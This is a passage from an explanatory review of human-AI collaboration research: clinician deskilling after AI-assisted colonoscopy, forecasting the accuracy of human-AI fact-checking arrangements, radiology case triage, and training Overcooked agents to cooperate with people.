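| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection in examinations done without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Based on its old records, a clinic would have expected doctors to find adenomas in 184 of the patients later examined without AI, but they found them in 145.

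The last row is also a surprise. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 points. Adding that to the old rate gives a forecast of 36.5% with AI, but the clinics reached only 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may have exaggerated the benefit, because doctors in the control groups had also been using AI and may have become worse without it. In the Polish data, AI seems to add 2.9 points compared with examinations done without it in the same months, but detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than before the AI arrived, a difference that is not statistically significant.

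### Patients, workload and calendar time

The date of an examination determined whether the AI was on or off, but the six-point fall comes from comparing two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. This let the clinics take more patients with symptoms or other medical reasons from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382.

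Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, argued that tired or hurried doctors could have missed more adenomas. This is plausible, but the rise in colonoscopies is weaker evidence for it than it appears. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and some of the extra ones probably replaced screening examinations that the same doctors used to do. Data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel would have helped to settle the question, but the researchers had none.

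The patients differed too. More of those in the later period were men, who have more adenomas, but the median age was 59 instead of 62, and younger people have fewer. After adjusting for age group and sex, the researchers still found 31% lower odds of detecting an adenoma in the later period. They could not adjust for every difference in patients who came off a waiting list, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

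Chance may also explain part of the fall in detection. The two clinics with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls, as would happen if their rates had been unusually high for a few months and then returned to normal. Detection fell by 15.1 points among the five female doctors and by 2.9 points among the 14 male doctors, so a few individuals may account for much of the result.

The detection rate with AI is the hardest finding for the theory of lost skill to explain. If doctors had become worse only at working unaided, their detection rate with AI should have stayed at or above its old level. A rate below that level suggests either that the doctors had become worse at searching even with help, or that something affected every examination, such as patients having fewer adenomas. A comparison with clinics that never received the AI would have shown whether detection was falling anyway.

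### Lost skill or a change of habit

The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment reacted to a message on the screen. The Polish doctors had no message or marks to react to, so if the AI did cause the fall, they must have carried the change over from the days when they used it. In the accuracy sum, H(x) would then depend on the arrangements a person has worked under in the past as well as the current one. This also matters in practice because a cyber-attack could suddenly leave doctors without the AI, as Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, pointed out.

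Skill here covers both recognising an adenoma and searching the bowel thoroughly enough to see it. Osmani doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a true skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. An earlier experiment, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, recorded less eye movement when people watched colonoscopies with AI. Someone used to waiting for the AI's marks might search less actively without them. Such a habit would lower detection just as much as a lost ability, but might be quicker to reverse.

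van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. The suggestion about records is a good one whatever the cause, but the Polish study did not measure whether doctors had improved at anything else.

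Budzyń and two co-authors, replying to the letter from van de Sande and colleagues, describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for trials to establish whether the effect is real. This seems about right, and is more cautious than the word "deskilling" in the study's title.

### Later colonoscopy studies

The most direct follow-up is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

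| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was that inexperienced doctors improved while they used the AI. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. For the experienced doctors, who are more comparable to those in Poland, the odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The bottom of that range would mean a fall of about five points, so a large lasting loss is unlikely, but the study doesn't rule out a moderate one.

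Pedersen and colleagues think the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. A loss that appears while doctors regularly use AI and fades after they stop would fit both studies, and would look more like a habit than a lost ability. But inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian study might have improved over two years of practice anyway, hiding a loss.

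A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with that explanation. As in Poland, its doctors used AI for some examinations and not for others throughout, but their detection without it did not decline. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) reports no evidence of deskilling and suggests that the doctors who were best at detection may have learned from the AI. It also urges caution, and Pedersen and colleagues note that three years is long enough for ordinary learning to affect the result. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

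In a much larger study, described in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, researchers compared about 107,000 colonoscopies at sites that received AI devices with about 227,000 at sites that did not, before and after the devices arrived. Having the devices available raised the odds of finding an adenoma by 22%. A general change in patients or workloads over time would have affected both sets of sites, so it is a less likely explanation here than in Poland. But the figure does not measure the same doctors' skill without AI. To measure that, researchers would need to switch the devices off for some examinations and compare those with examinations at the sites that never had them.

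## A fact-checking experiment that predicted the combined result

CoDoC's designers forecast how well it would screen mammograms but did not test the forecast with radiologists at work. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) made and tested forecasts for fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a working paper revised in August 2026. They first measured how accurately people judged statements when they could see an AI's assessment. From this they forecast the accuracy of four other ways of dividing the work, then tested those four and the original arrangement with new participants. Every forecast was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. This is the strongest case for relying on earlier data, although the data did not come from people working alone.

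### The task and the AI

A sample of people recruited online, roughly matching the US adult population, judged whether statements written from Wikipedia pages were true. About 65% of the statements were true. For each one, people saw the AI's estimate of the chance that it was true, a link to a Google search on the subject, and a slider for their own estimate. An estimate above 50% counted as "true". People learned the right answer before moving on to the next statement. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

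The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, and it had no internet access. The researchers calibrated it by sorting its raw scores into 200 bins and replacing each score with the share of statements in that bin that were true. After calibration, about 70% of the statements with a score of 70% are true.

### What V(x) measures

V(x) is the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly when shown x, the AI's estimate of the chance that the statement is true. In the accuracy sum, x stood for a kind of case instead. In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI's estimate always displayed, and the researchers fitted a curve for V to the 45,030 answers. People were right 62% of the time when the estimate was 50%, about 73% when it was 24%, and about 79% when it was 81%.

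Economists call a quantity like V a sufficient statistic. A designer who knows V, and how often the AI gives each assessment, can forecast the accuracy of any arrangement without knowing why people answer as they do. Whether people are lazy, stubborn or well informed, V already includes the effect on their accuracy.

This works only if V does not depend on the policy. People told "70%" must be equally accurate whether the AI assigned 70% to every statement that gets that message, or 50% to half of them and 90% to the other half. Under this assumption, unlike the fixed-human one, a new policy can change people's accuracy on a given case, but only by changing the number they are told.

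The assumption holds exactly for an ideal reasoner whose own evidence is independent of the AI's once we know whether the statement is true. Such a person would combine the two like this:

odds of "true" = x / (1 − x) × strength of own evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the statement were true than if it were false. The AI's message affects accuracy only through x, so two messages with the same x lead to the same accuracy.

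The assumption can also hold when people change how hard they work. Suppose they search less carefully when the AI seems sure. If they choose their effort after seeing x, and the quality of their evidence depends only on that effort and on x, then their accuracy still depends only on x. The assumption can hold even if people give x too much or too little weight, as long as they always give it the same weight.

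The assumption fails when people and the AI have overlapping information. In the extreme case, a person already has all the information the AI has. If "50%" appears only on statements that this information leaves completely uncertain, the person is unsure too and gets half of them right. If it appears on a mixture of statements that the information shows to be true and statements that it shows to be false, the person gets them all right. Wording could also break the assumption, if people react differently to "likely true" and "81%". The researchers avoided this by always giving a number.

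### When the AI should decide

A calibrated AI that decides by itself picks the likelier answer, so it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The designer should therefore:

automate when max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

This is the same comparison as in the standard learning-to-defer rule, except that V(x) is the accuracy of someone who can see the AI's assessment. At an assessment of 81%, the AI alone would be right 81% of the time and a person with its help 79%, so the AI should decide. At 50%, the AI would be right half the time and the person 62%, so the person should decide. The two accuracies are equal at assessments of about 33% and 69%, and the best policy gives people the cases in between.

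An ideal reasoner would never do worse than an AI whose assessment they can see, because they could always copy it. If people reasoned this way, automation could save time but not raise accuracy. It raises accuracy in this experiment only because people sometimes overrule the AI when they shouldn't.

The shape of V also determines whether people should see the AI's assessment of the statements they keep. When people see an assessment of 24% for one statement and 81% for another, their average accuracy is 76%. Showing them about 52% for both would reduce it to roughly 63%. The data are consistent with V curving upwards like this across its whole range, in which case more detail is always better. But V curves only slightly between 33% and 69%, so people gain very little from seeing the AI's exact assessment when it is unsure about a statement.

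### What automation tells people about the remaining cases

Suppose an AI gives 40 of 100 statements a 90% chance of being true and the other 60 a 45% chance, and 63 are true (36 of the first group and 27 of the second). Someone who knows only this overall share should lean towards "true" when unsure. Once the AI decides the first 40, only 45% of the rest are true, so the same person should now lean towards "false" when unsure, even though those 60 statements haven't changed.

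If people don't see the AI's individual assessments, their forecast accuracy on the remaining statements is:

V( E[θ | delegated] )

Here θ is the AI's assessment of a single statement, and E[θ | delegated] is its average over the statements that go to people, which is also the share of those statements that are true. In one arrangement the researchers tested, automation lowered this share from 65% to 57%, and the predicted accuracy of people who knew only the share fell from 67% to 64%.

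Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much ignoring this effect would matter with an AI that may classify statements as "true" but never as "false". The AI would classify every statement it gave more than a 58% chance of being true and leave the rest to people. A forecast based on people who knew only that 65% of all statements were true gives 61.2% accuracy on the rest, while V gives 65.3%. The first forecast is lower because it uses answers from people who expected most statements to be true, but the AI has removed the statements most likely to be true. A designer who relied on that forecast would underestimate people's accuracy by about four percentage points and might automate too much.

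The researchers never ran this arrangement, so the four points are the difference between two forecasts, not an observed error. The higher forecast also assumes that people know the new mix of true and false statements. If nobody tells them that the AI has taken the likely true statements, just as nobody told the galaxy classifiers their mix, they may do no better than the lower forecast until they notice.

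### Five arrangements in the second stage

In a plan dated July 2024 for *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) committed to testing whether V stayed the same under other policies. They set out the five policies and their cut-offs in an August amendment, after the first stage and before the second, so they could not choose policies afterwards that happened to fit. They added the "stoplight" policy at this point because it would make the test harder.

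In September 2024, each of 2,000 new participants judged 40 statements, eight under each policy, in random order. The forecasts below use V from the first stage.

| Who decides | What people are told | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI below 33% and above 69%, people otherwise | The AI's assessment | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI below 40% and above 67%, people otherwise | That 57% of these statements are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
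| People | The AI's assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People | One of three numbers: 24%, 57% or 81% (stoplight) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People | That 65% of all statements are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

As forecast, the best arrangement divided the work between people and the AI. It scored 1.6 points higher than the 73.3% the AI would have scored alone. Showing people the AI's assessment of the statements they kept made no significant difference. When people judged every statement, showing them AI assessments limited to three numbers worked as well as showing the full range.

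The forecasts for the two arrangements with automation look almost perfect, but they were the easiest to get right. The AI decided more than half of the statements in each, and the researchers calculated its accuracy on those from its calibrated assessments. Any error in forecasting people's accuracy is therefore more than halved in the overall accuracy. In the first row, people also saw the same kind of message about the same kind of statement as in the first stage. That forecast depended on people reacting as before once the easy statements were removed, but it did not depend on using one number to represent a mixture of assessments.

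The second and fourth rows are a harder test of the assumption, because each number people saw stood for many different assessments. In the stoplight arrangement, V predicted 73% accuracy for the message "24%" and 79% for "81%". Actual accuracy was 73% and 78%. Forecasts based on people who had seen no AI assessments would have been 61% and 74%. Their larger errors are unsurprising, since they could not account for the help people got from the message.

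The second row is a fairer comparison. It shows the usual form of deferral, in which the AI decides the clear statements and people judge the rest without its help. People who had seen no AI assessments got 64% right on the statements between 40% and 67%, the same as the figure from V, so the fixed-human assumption would have given an equally good forecast here. The AI removed statements from both ends, which moved the share of true ones by only eight points and gave people little reason to change their answers. The hypothetical AI that decides only "true" removes statements from one end, and in that case the two methods give different forecasts.

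### Where the forecasts missed

The two largest errors were in opposite directions. People who saw the AI's assessments did 1.2 points worse than forecast, while people who saw none did 1.6 points better. The forecast gain from showing the assessments was 6.2 points, but the actual gain was 3.5. An organisation using the forecasts to decide whether to buy the AI to help its fact-checkers would have expected almost twice the benefit it got, even though each forecast was off by less than two points. A joint test of the forecasts gives a p-value of 0.01, so the errors are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

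The 1.2-point error isn't evidence against the assumption, because the arrangement was the same in both stages. People did worse in the second stage, where they judged 40 statements instead of 30, worked a little faster, and saw several AI fact-checkers in a session instead of just one. Whatever the reason, two groups of similar people, two months apart, differed by nearly as much as the 1.6-point gain from dividing the work rather than fully automating it.

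The error for people who saw no assessments is a real violation, because it grows to 2.0 points when the first-stage V is replaced with one from the second stage, which removes any difference between the groups. The likely cause is that statements the AI is sure about are also somewhat easier for people. If people's evidence were independent of the AI's, the accuracy of ideal reasoners who could not see the AI's assessments would follow a straight line as those assessments rose from 0 to 100%. The actual line was curved, and people did better than expected when the assessments were near 0 or 100%. A message of "65% are true" therefore covers some statements that people find easy, whereas an AI assessment of 65% covers mostly doubtful ones.

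The overlap between the AI's assessments and those of people working without them is small, with a correlation of 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. If people and the AI had had exactly the same information, the forecast would have been 73.5%, 4.6 points above the result.

The researchers argue that their best policy probably remains the best despite this. They need only a weaker assumption: that people's accuracy depends on the whole spread of AI assessments behind a message, and that people do at least as well when they learn which of those assessments applies. Nothing in the data contradicts this assumption. The ranking of the policies is therefore more certain than the size of the differences between them.

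### Less effort and too much confidence

People did work less with the AI's help. They spent 44.6 seconds on each statement when they saw its assessments and 48.3 when they didn't, and consulted an outside source for 63% of statements instead of 69%. They also did less when the AI was more certain. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's confidence was 100% than when it was 50%.

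This had little effect on the quality of people's own evidence. Across all statements, the chance that this evidence would lead to the right answer fell by an estimated 0.1 points. The clearest loss was on statements that the AI put below 25%, where the chance fell by an estimated 2.7 points. V already includes such losses because the researchers measured it while people were reacting to the AI in this way. A forecast that added the AI's information to the answers of people working without it would have left these losses out.

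The bigger problem was how people combined the evidence. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that people gave the AI's assessment about 0.8 times the weight it deserved and their own evidence 1.6 times. Suppose the AI gives a statement a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of one to four, and a person finds evidence that is three times as likely if the statement is true as if it is false. The correct odds are then three to four, so the statement is probably false. With the weights people used, the odds become about 5.8 to 3.0, so they answer "true".

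People were badly overconfident in general. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. According to the researchers' model, correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave the AI's assessment would add only 0.1 points. These estimates depend on extra assumptions, including that everyone combines evidence in the same way, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

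A designer might try to correct people's errors by exaggerating the AI's assessments, for instance by displaying "100%" for anything above 75%. Based on how people responded to honest assessments, this would raise accuracy to 74.7% without automation. But people would eventually learn what "100%" really meant, and accuracy would then be 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% forecast for honest assessments, because the exaggeration hides useful differences between statements. The researchers calculated the 74.7% and 73.3% figures but did not test them. The first forecast is an example of the error Lucas described in economic policy, because it assumes that people will keep responding to a number in the same way after its meaning changes.

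### A forecast for a stronger AI

If V describes people rather than a particular AI, it should also predict what happens when the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's assessments with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and kept V from the 2024 participants. They used 5,000 of the statements and let the new model search the web.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
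| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's assessment | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of the work | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

In this forecast, people still decide about one statement in seven but barely improve accuracy. Most of the statements they receive are near the cut-offs of 33% and 69%, where they and the AI are about equally accurate. With GPT-4o, requiring a person to make every decision would have been slightly better than full automation, but here it would lower accuracy by more than three points.

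Even the small remaining gain may overstate how much people would add. They were right 62% of the time on statements that GPT-4o put at 50%, but they could look things up and GPT-4o could not. A statement that a much stronger model still can't settle after a web search is probably harder for people too, and their searches are likely to turn up the same pages. This kind of overlap makes V unreliable. Some of these statements may also have no clear answer. When the researchers checked 20 of the new model's apparent errors, they found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. Finding out how much of the gain is real would require testing new participants with the new model.

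### Which earlier data were enough

The success of these forecasts doesn't show that data on people working alone can predict the combined result. People who work without AI know, at most, what share of all statements is true, so their answers give V only at x = 65% and don't show how they would respond to 24% or 81%. The researchers had to have people work with the AI and record their answers across the whole range before they could forecast anything else.

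But they did not need data from each arrangement. An organisation that already shows its staff an AI's assessment of every case could estimate V from its own records, then forecast what would happen if the AI began to decide some of them. It would have to check that the assessments were calibrated, and that its staff had seen enough cases at each level. This would take much less work than testing dozens of cut-offs.

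The experiment's conditions also made V more likely to stay stable. The median first-stage session lasted 44 minutes, including training, and in the second stage people judged only eight statements under each arrangement. They had no time to tire of judging doubtful statements, or to lose skill as the Polish endoscopists may have done. They also learned the right answer every time, so they could correct a mistaken idea of how reliable the AI was. A moderator who has spent a year on the doubtful cases, and rarely finds out whether she was right, might have a different V.

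### Radiologists and an untested division of cases

Two of the same researchers had already worked out how to divide cases between an AI and professionals, but without the second stage. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, first released in 2023), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients at Stanford's hospital. They saw the AI's predictions for some readings and the patient's clinical history for some. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five specialists.

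The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists did better with its help when it gave a confident prediction that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI was not given, did help. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and treated it as independent evidence even though much of it came from the same X-ray. If a radiologist's judgment and the AI's prediction are both based on the same faint shadow, the prediction adds little, but the radiologists counted the shadow twice.

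The researchers used these results to calculate how best to assign cases at each level of AI confidence. For airspace opacity (cloudy patches in the lungs), most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see its prediction. If missing the condition is harmful enough, people should take part in about half of the cases. The policy with the fewest serious mistakes would also save $4.90 of the roughly $10 that each reading costs, compared with leaving every case to an unaided radiologist.

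These predicted gains depend on the fixed-human assumption. During the experiment, radiologists read the full range of X-rays, but under the recommended policy they would read only those the AI was unsure about. Agarwal and colleagues warn that such a system could change how difficult radiologists expect their cases to be, and they leave the question to future work.

The good results in fact-checking offer only limited reassurance here. In the radiology data, even among patients with the same diagnosis, unaided radiologists rated a condition as more likely when the AI also did, so the two shared a good deal of information. V could still forecast the results if radiologists saw the AI's prediction for every case they received, provided their reaction to each prediction stayed the same. But the recommended policy hides those predictions, and V's forecasts then depend on the radiologist's evidence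 being independent of the AI's.

In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggested training AI tools to focus on information that people aren't already using. This would make the tools' evidence more independent and V easier to rely on. A second stage could test the forecast for the existing AI by giving radiologists only the X-rays that the policy assigns to them, telling them how the AI chose these, and measuring their accuracy.

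## A cooking game played with partners trained on recorded human play

Agarwal and colleagues based their forecasts on records of people working with the AI, but designers often have only records of people working without it. To test how useful such records are, researchers have used a cooking game that a person and an AI play as a team. They recorded people playing with each other, built a model of a human player from the recordings, and trained an AI to play well with that model. Then real people played with the AI.

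The game has no triage policy, since both players act at every moment. But the AI can still change which situations the person faces (the case mix) and how the person responds to them.

### The kitchen and the cloned player

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At every step, each cook moves one square, stands still or uses whatever is in front of them.

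The researchers designed five kitchens, each with its own difficulty. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for different jobs. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop where the cooks block each other unless they move in the same direction. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, it is quicker to pass onions across a central counter than to carry them round it.

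Pairs of people recruited online supplied 12 to 17 usable games per kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long. Carroll and colleagues turned these into a model of a player by behavioural cloning, which means imitating recorded actions. Every recorded moment becomes an example, with the situation as the question and the person's action as the answer. The method chooses the model ĥ that makes the recorded actions most probable:

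maximise Σ log ĥ(aₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action the person took, and ĥ(a | s) is the estimated human policy.

The researchers used the clone to train the AI that people would play with. The clone controlled one cook and the AI controlled the other, learning by reinforcement learning with a reward for the soups the team served. In most kitchens, the AI first practised with a copy of itself and then increasingly with the clone. Without that first stage, it tended to let the clone do all the work.

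They compared this AI with two others that used no human data. One had trained only with copies of itself (self-play), and the other had trained in a group of three AIs. For a first test, they made a second clone from the half of the recordings they had held back. The two AIs without human data scored very well with AIs trained the same way but far worse with this clone. The AI trained on human data did better with the clone than either of them.

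### Sixty people in five kitchens

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one of the three AIs. Teams with the clone-trained AI scored highest in three kitchens. In the other two kitchens, they did about as well as teams with the better of the remaining AIs. The clone-trained AI's overall advantage over each of the other AIs was statistically significant. In some kitchens, people scored more with it than pairs of people had scored together.

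The recordings helped because the AI learned from them that partners vary. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play AI used only one of the two pots, and would wait beside it while the person filled the other. In Coordination Ring, it played as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept colliding with people until they gave way. The clone-trained AI used both pots in the first layout, and in the second it usually carried onions in whichever direction the person had chosen.

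However, its lead was smaller with real people than with the second clone. Carroll and colleagues think this is because people learned their partner's habits. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play AI always took the same route to deliver a soup, even when someone was standing in the way. People noticed this and kept clear, which a clone couldn't do. The test with the clone therefore made the self-play AI look like a worse partner than it was.

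Some people hardly tried to cook and instead watched the AI or got in its way, apparently to find out what would make it fail, since they knew it was a machine. The researchers discarded 41 of a possible 300 games because of such behaviour, or because the person did nothing or the game ended early. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over the self-play AI just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Excluding these games makes sense in a study of cooperation, but people at work might test a newly installed system in the same way.

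### Three errors in a model of the person

The AI is trained to maximise V(m, ĥ), the average score when machine policy m plays with the clone ĥ. When the AI plays with people, the average score is V(m, hₘ), where hₘ is how people play when their partner follows m. The clone can differ from hₘ for three reasons, and more recordings of human pairs would fully correct only one of them.

Carroll and colleagues' two clones show the effect of too little data almost in isolation, because both were trained on games between people and neither can adapt to a partner. When playing with the second clone, an AI trained with that clone scored higher than an AI trained with the first. Using the wrong clone was more serious for a planning program, which calculated its best moves by assuming that its partner would do exactly what the clone predicted. The program did well when it had the clone that matched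 its partner, but with the other one it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game.

The second error comes from situations missing from the recorded games. A small mistake can put a clone in a position that no recorded player was in, so it has no example of how to get out. Some clones repeatedly walked into each other, so the researchers made them move at random after three steps in the same place. The researchers had also removed games that scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone, which left the clones with few examples of weak play. Recording more games between competent pairs would add few examples of weak play or of recovering from unusual positions.

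Models trained on recorded human play can fail to learn rare behaviour even when the records include it. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) examined such models, called clones, in a cooperative card game where players give each other hints. The clones learned common conventions but not rarer ones. On a measure of how players use indirect hints about colour, people scored +61 percentage points and the clones scored −6, which was not clearly different from zero.

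The third source of error is that people change how they play in response to the AI partner. Recordings of human pairs, however many there are, contain no examples of this. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) found that people playing with an AI tended to deliver the finished dishes themselves rather than put onions in the pot, while the team's score stayed the same. A forecast could therefore be right about the score even if it was wrong about what the person would do.

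Improvement from ordinary practice can easily be mistaken for adjustment to an AI partner. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), scores rose as people played more games. The players were probably learning the game as well as adjusting to their partners, since they met the AIs in random order and about half of them were new to Overcooked.

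To address the second and third errors, Carroll and colleagues suggested recording people playing with the current AI, retraining the clone on those games, and repeating the process, but they did not try this. Each new AI might change how people play, so the recordings would always be one version behind unless the changes became smaller each time. Straitouri and colleagues' on-policy stage, in which the actual person is in control part of the time, has a similar purpose.

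### A varied set of simulated partners

Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the clone helped only because its erratic play made the AI handle more situations, not because it resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, but accepted that training in a wide enough range of situations might provide most of the benefit without human data.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested fictitious co-play, a method built on that possibility. They trained 32 AIs separately by self-play and kept three versions of each, from the start, middle and end of training. A new AI then learned to play with all 96. AIs trained separately settle on different habits, such as which way to go round a ring, and the early versions stand in for less skilled players.

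In 20 one-minute games each, 114 people delivered significantly more soups with this AI than with one trained on a human clone. They also preferred it, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.047). The AI needed to train with early versions of its partners to do this well. Paired with a clone of human players, it delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 if it had trained with finished partners alone. With a partner that moved at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0.

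So part of the advantage may have come from practice with bad players, who were largely missing from Carroll and colleagues' recordings. Strouse and colleagues also had less data for their clone, the AI's practice partner. They recorded five games per kitchen, compared with 12 to 17 in the earlier study, and used only half of them to train the clone. Their experiment shows that training with varied simulated partners can work better than training with a clone built from a small set of human recordings, but not that human recordings are unnecessary.

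Training data from simulated partners also lacks some situations that arise with people. Self-play AIs are all trained to maximise the score, whereas a person may simply prefer to cook with tomatoes. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an AI trained by fictitious co-play that ignored a person's attempts to make tomato soup and added onions, which made the soup worthless.

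### Which approach works better with real players

Liang and colleagues compared the two approaches with 80 people in two difficult kitchens, Counter Circuit and a new version, Multi-strategy Counter. In the new kitchen, cooks can make onion or tomato soup, and the wrong ingredient can ruin a dish. The table gives average scores.

| What the AI practised with | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
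|---|---|---|
| A clone of human players | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Self-play AIs and their earlier versions | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Simulated partners rewarded for differing from each other | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Partners generated from those simulated ones | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Generated partners adjusted towards human recordings | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The first two rows show the opposite of Strouse and colleagues' result. Liang and colleagues used only eight self-play AIs instead of 32, so this time the simulated approach had the smaller supply. That probably doesn't explain the whole reversal, because when Strouse and colleagues tested with a clone, cutting from 32 to eight AIs lowered deliveries only from 10.6 to 9.1. The choice of kitchens may also matter, since Strouse and colleagues averaged over five.

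The AIs in the last two rows were trained with partners from a generative model, which learns to describe a partner's style as a short list of numbers. Changing the numbers produces new partners, including some that mix styles from the training data. Liang and colleagues trained the model on many simulated games, then used a few human games to steer it towards styles that people use. This method gave the highest scores in both kitchens, but in the new kitchen its lead over the AI trained with a clone was not statistically significant.

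In an earlier attempt, Liang and colleagues had only 11 human games to adjust the model for the new kitchen. The resulting AI scored 34 with real people when they retrained the whole model on these games, and 104 when they retrained only the part that chooses a partner's actions. They attribute the lower score to overfitting to this small set of games, and found that keeping the retrained model closer to the original largely fixed the problem.

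Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, used the same kind of model without human games. Instead of drawing partners at random, a second program searches for those that the AI handles badly, using a measure called regret:

regret = V(P, P) − V(P, C)

V(P, P) is what simulated partner P scores with a copy of itself, and V(P, C) is what it scores with the AI in training. Regret is the first score minus the second. A partner that scores 100 with its copy and 40 with the AI has a regret of 60, so the AI has something to learn from it. A partner that never cooks scores 0 with both, so its regret is 0. When the researchers searched only for the lowest V(P, C), they found partners that stood still in a corner.

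With 40 real players, this AI beat the one trained on a human clone in both kitchens. In Multi-strategy Counter, it also scored 38% more than the best earlier method tested, but in Counter Circuit it was not significantly better than the two leading simulated methods. The statistical tests appear to overstate the evidence. One p-value is below 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which is hardly possible if each player is treated as one data point. The comparison also left out Liang and colleagues' combination of simulated and human data, so it does not show that human recordings have nothing to add.

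Researchers still often use clones to test their AIs before, or instead of, recruiting people. Published scores collected in *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) suggest that this can lead a developer to choose the AI that works less well with people. Fictitious co-play scored 157 with a clone and 119 with people, while a method called PECAN scored 105 with a clone and 134 with people. These figures come from separate studies with different designs, so the gaps are only a rough guide.

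### Adjusting to the player during play

An AI that adapts to its current partner relies less on an accurate forecast of how that person will play. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) trained an AI to choose its moves using up to five previous rounds with the same partner. The AI learned from simulated partners with hidden preferences, such as avoiding dishes, and from the moves of other AIs that had learned to play well with each of those partners.

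In Coordination Ring, 36 people played eight rounds in a row with each of four AIs. They averaged 63.5 points with this one and 53.0 with the next best, and half of them chose it as their favourite partner. But the margins of error overlap, and people rated it only slightly more adaptive than the runner-up, at 3.1 against 2.9. The clearest evidence that the AI improves as it plays more rounds with a partner comes from simulation, where it took between one and six rounds to recover after a sudden change of partner. Real players also change how they play, but they may do so gradually and in response to the AI.

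The AI performed worse in simulation when it looked back more than five rounds. Wang and colleagues think this is because the oldest rounds no longer reflected how the partner was playing. If so, even records of the same person playing with the same AI can go out of date within a session.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an AI in varied kitchens as well as with varied partners, much as Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019. The AI also learned to predict what would happen next, which requires some idea of what the partner will do. When 73 people played in the Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit kitchens, it scored significantly higher than five rival AIs, even though four of them had trained in those kitchens and it had not. The players also rated it the most adaptive.

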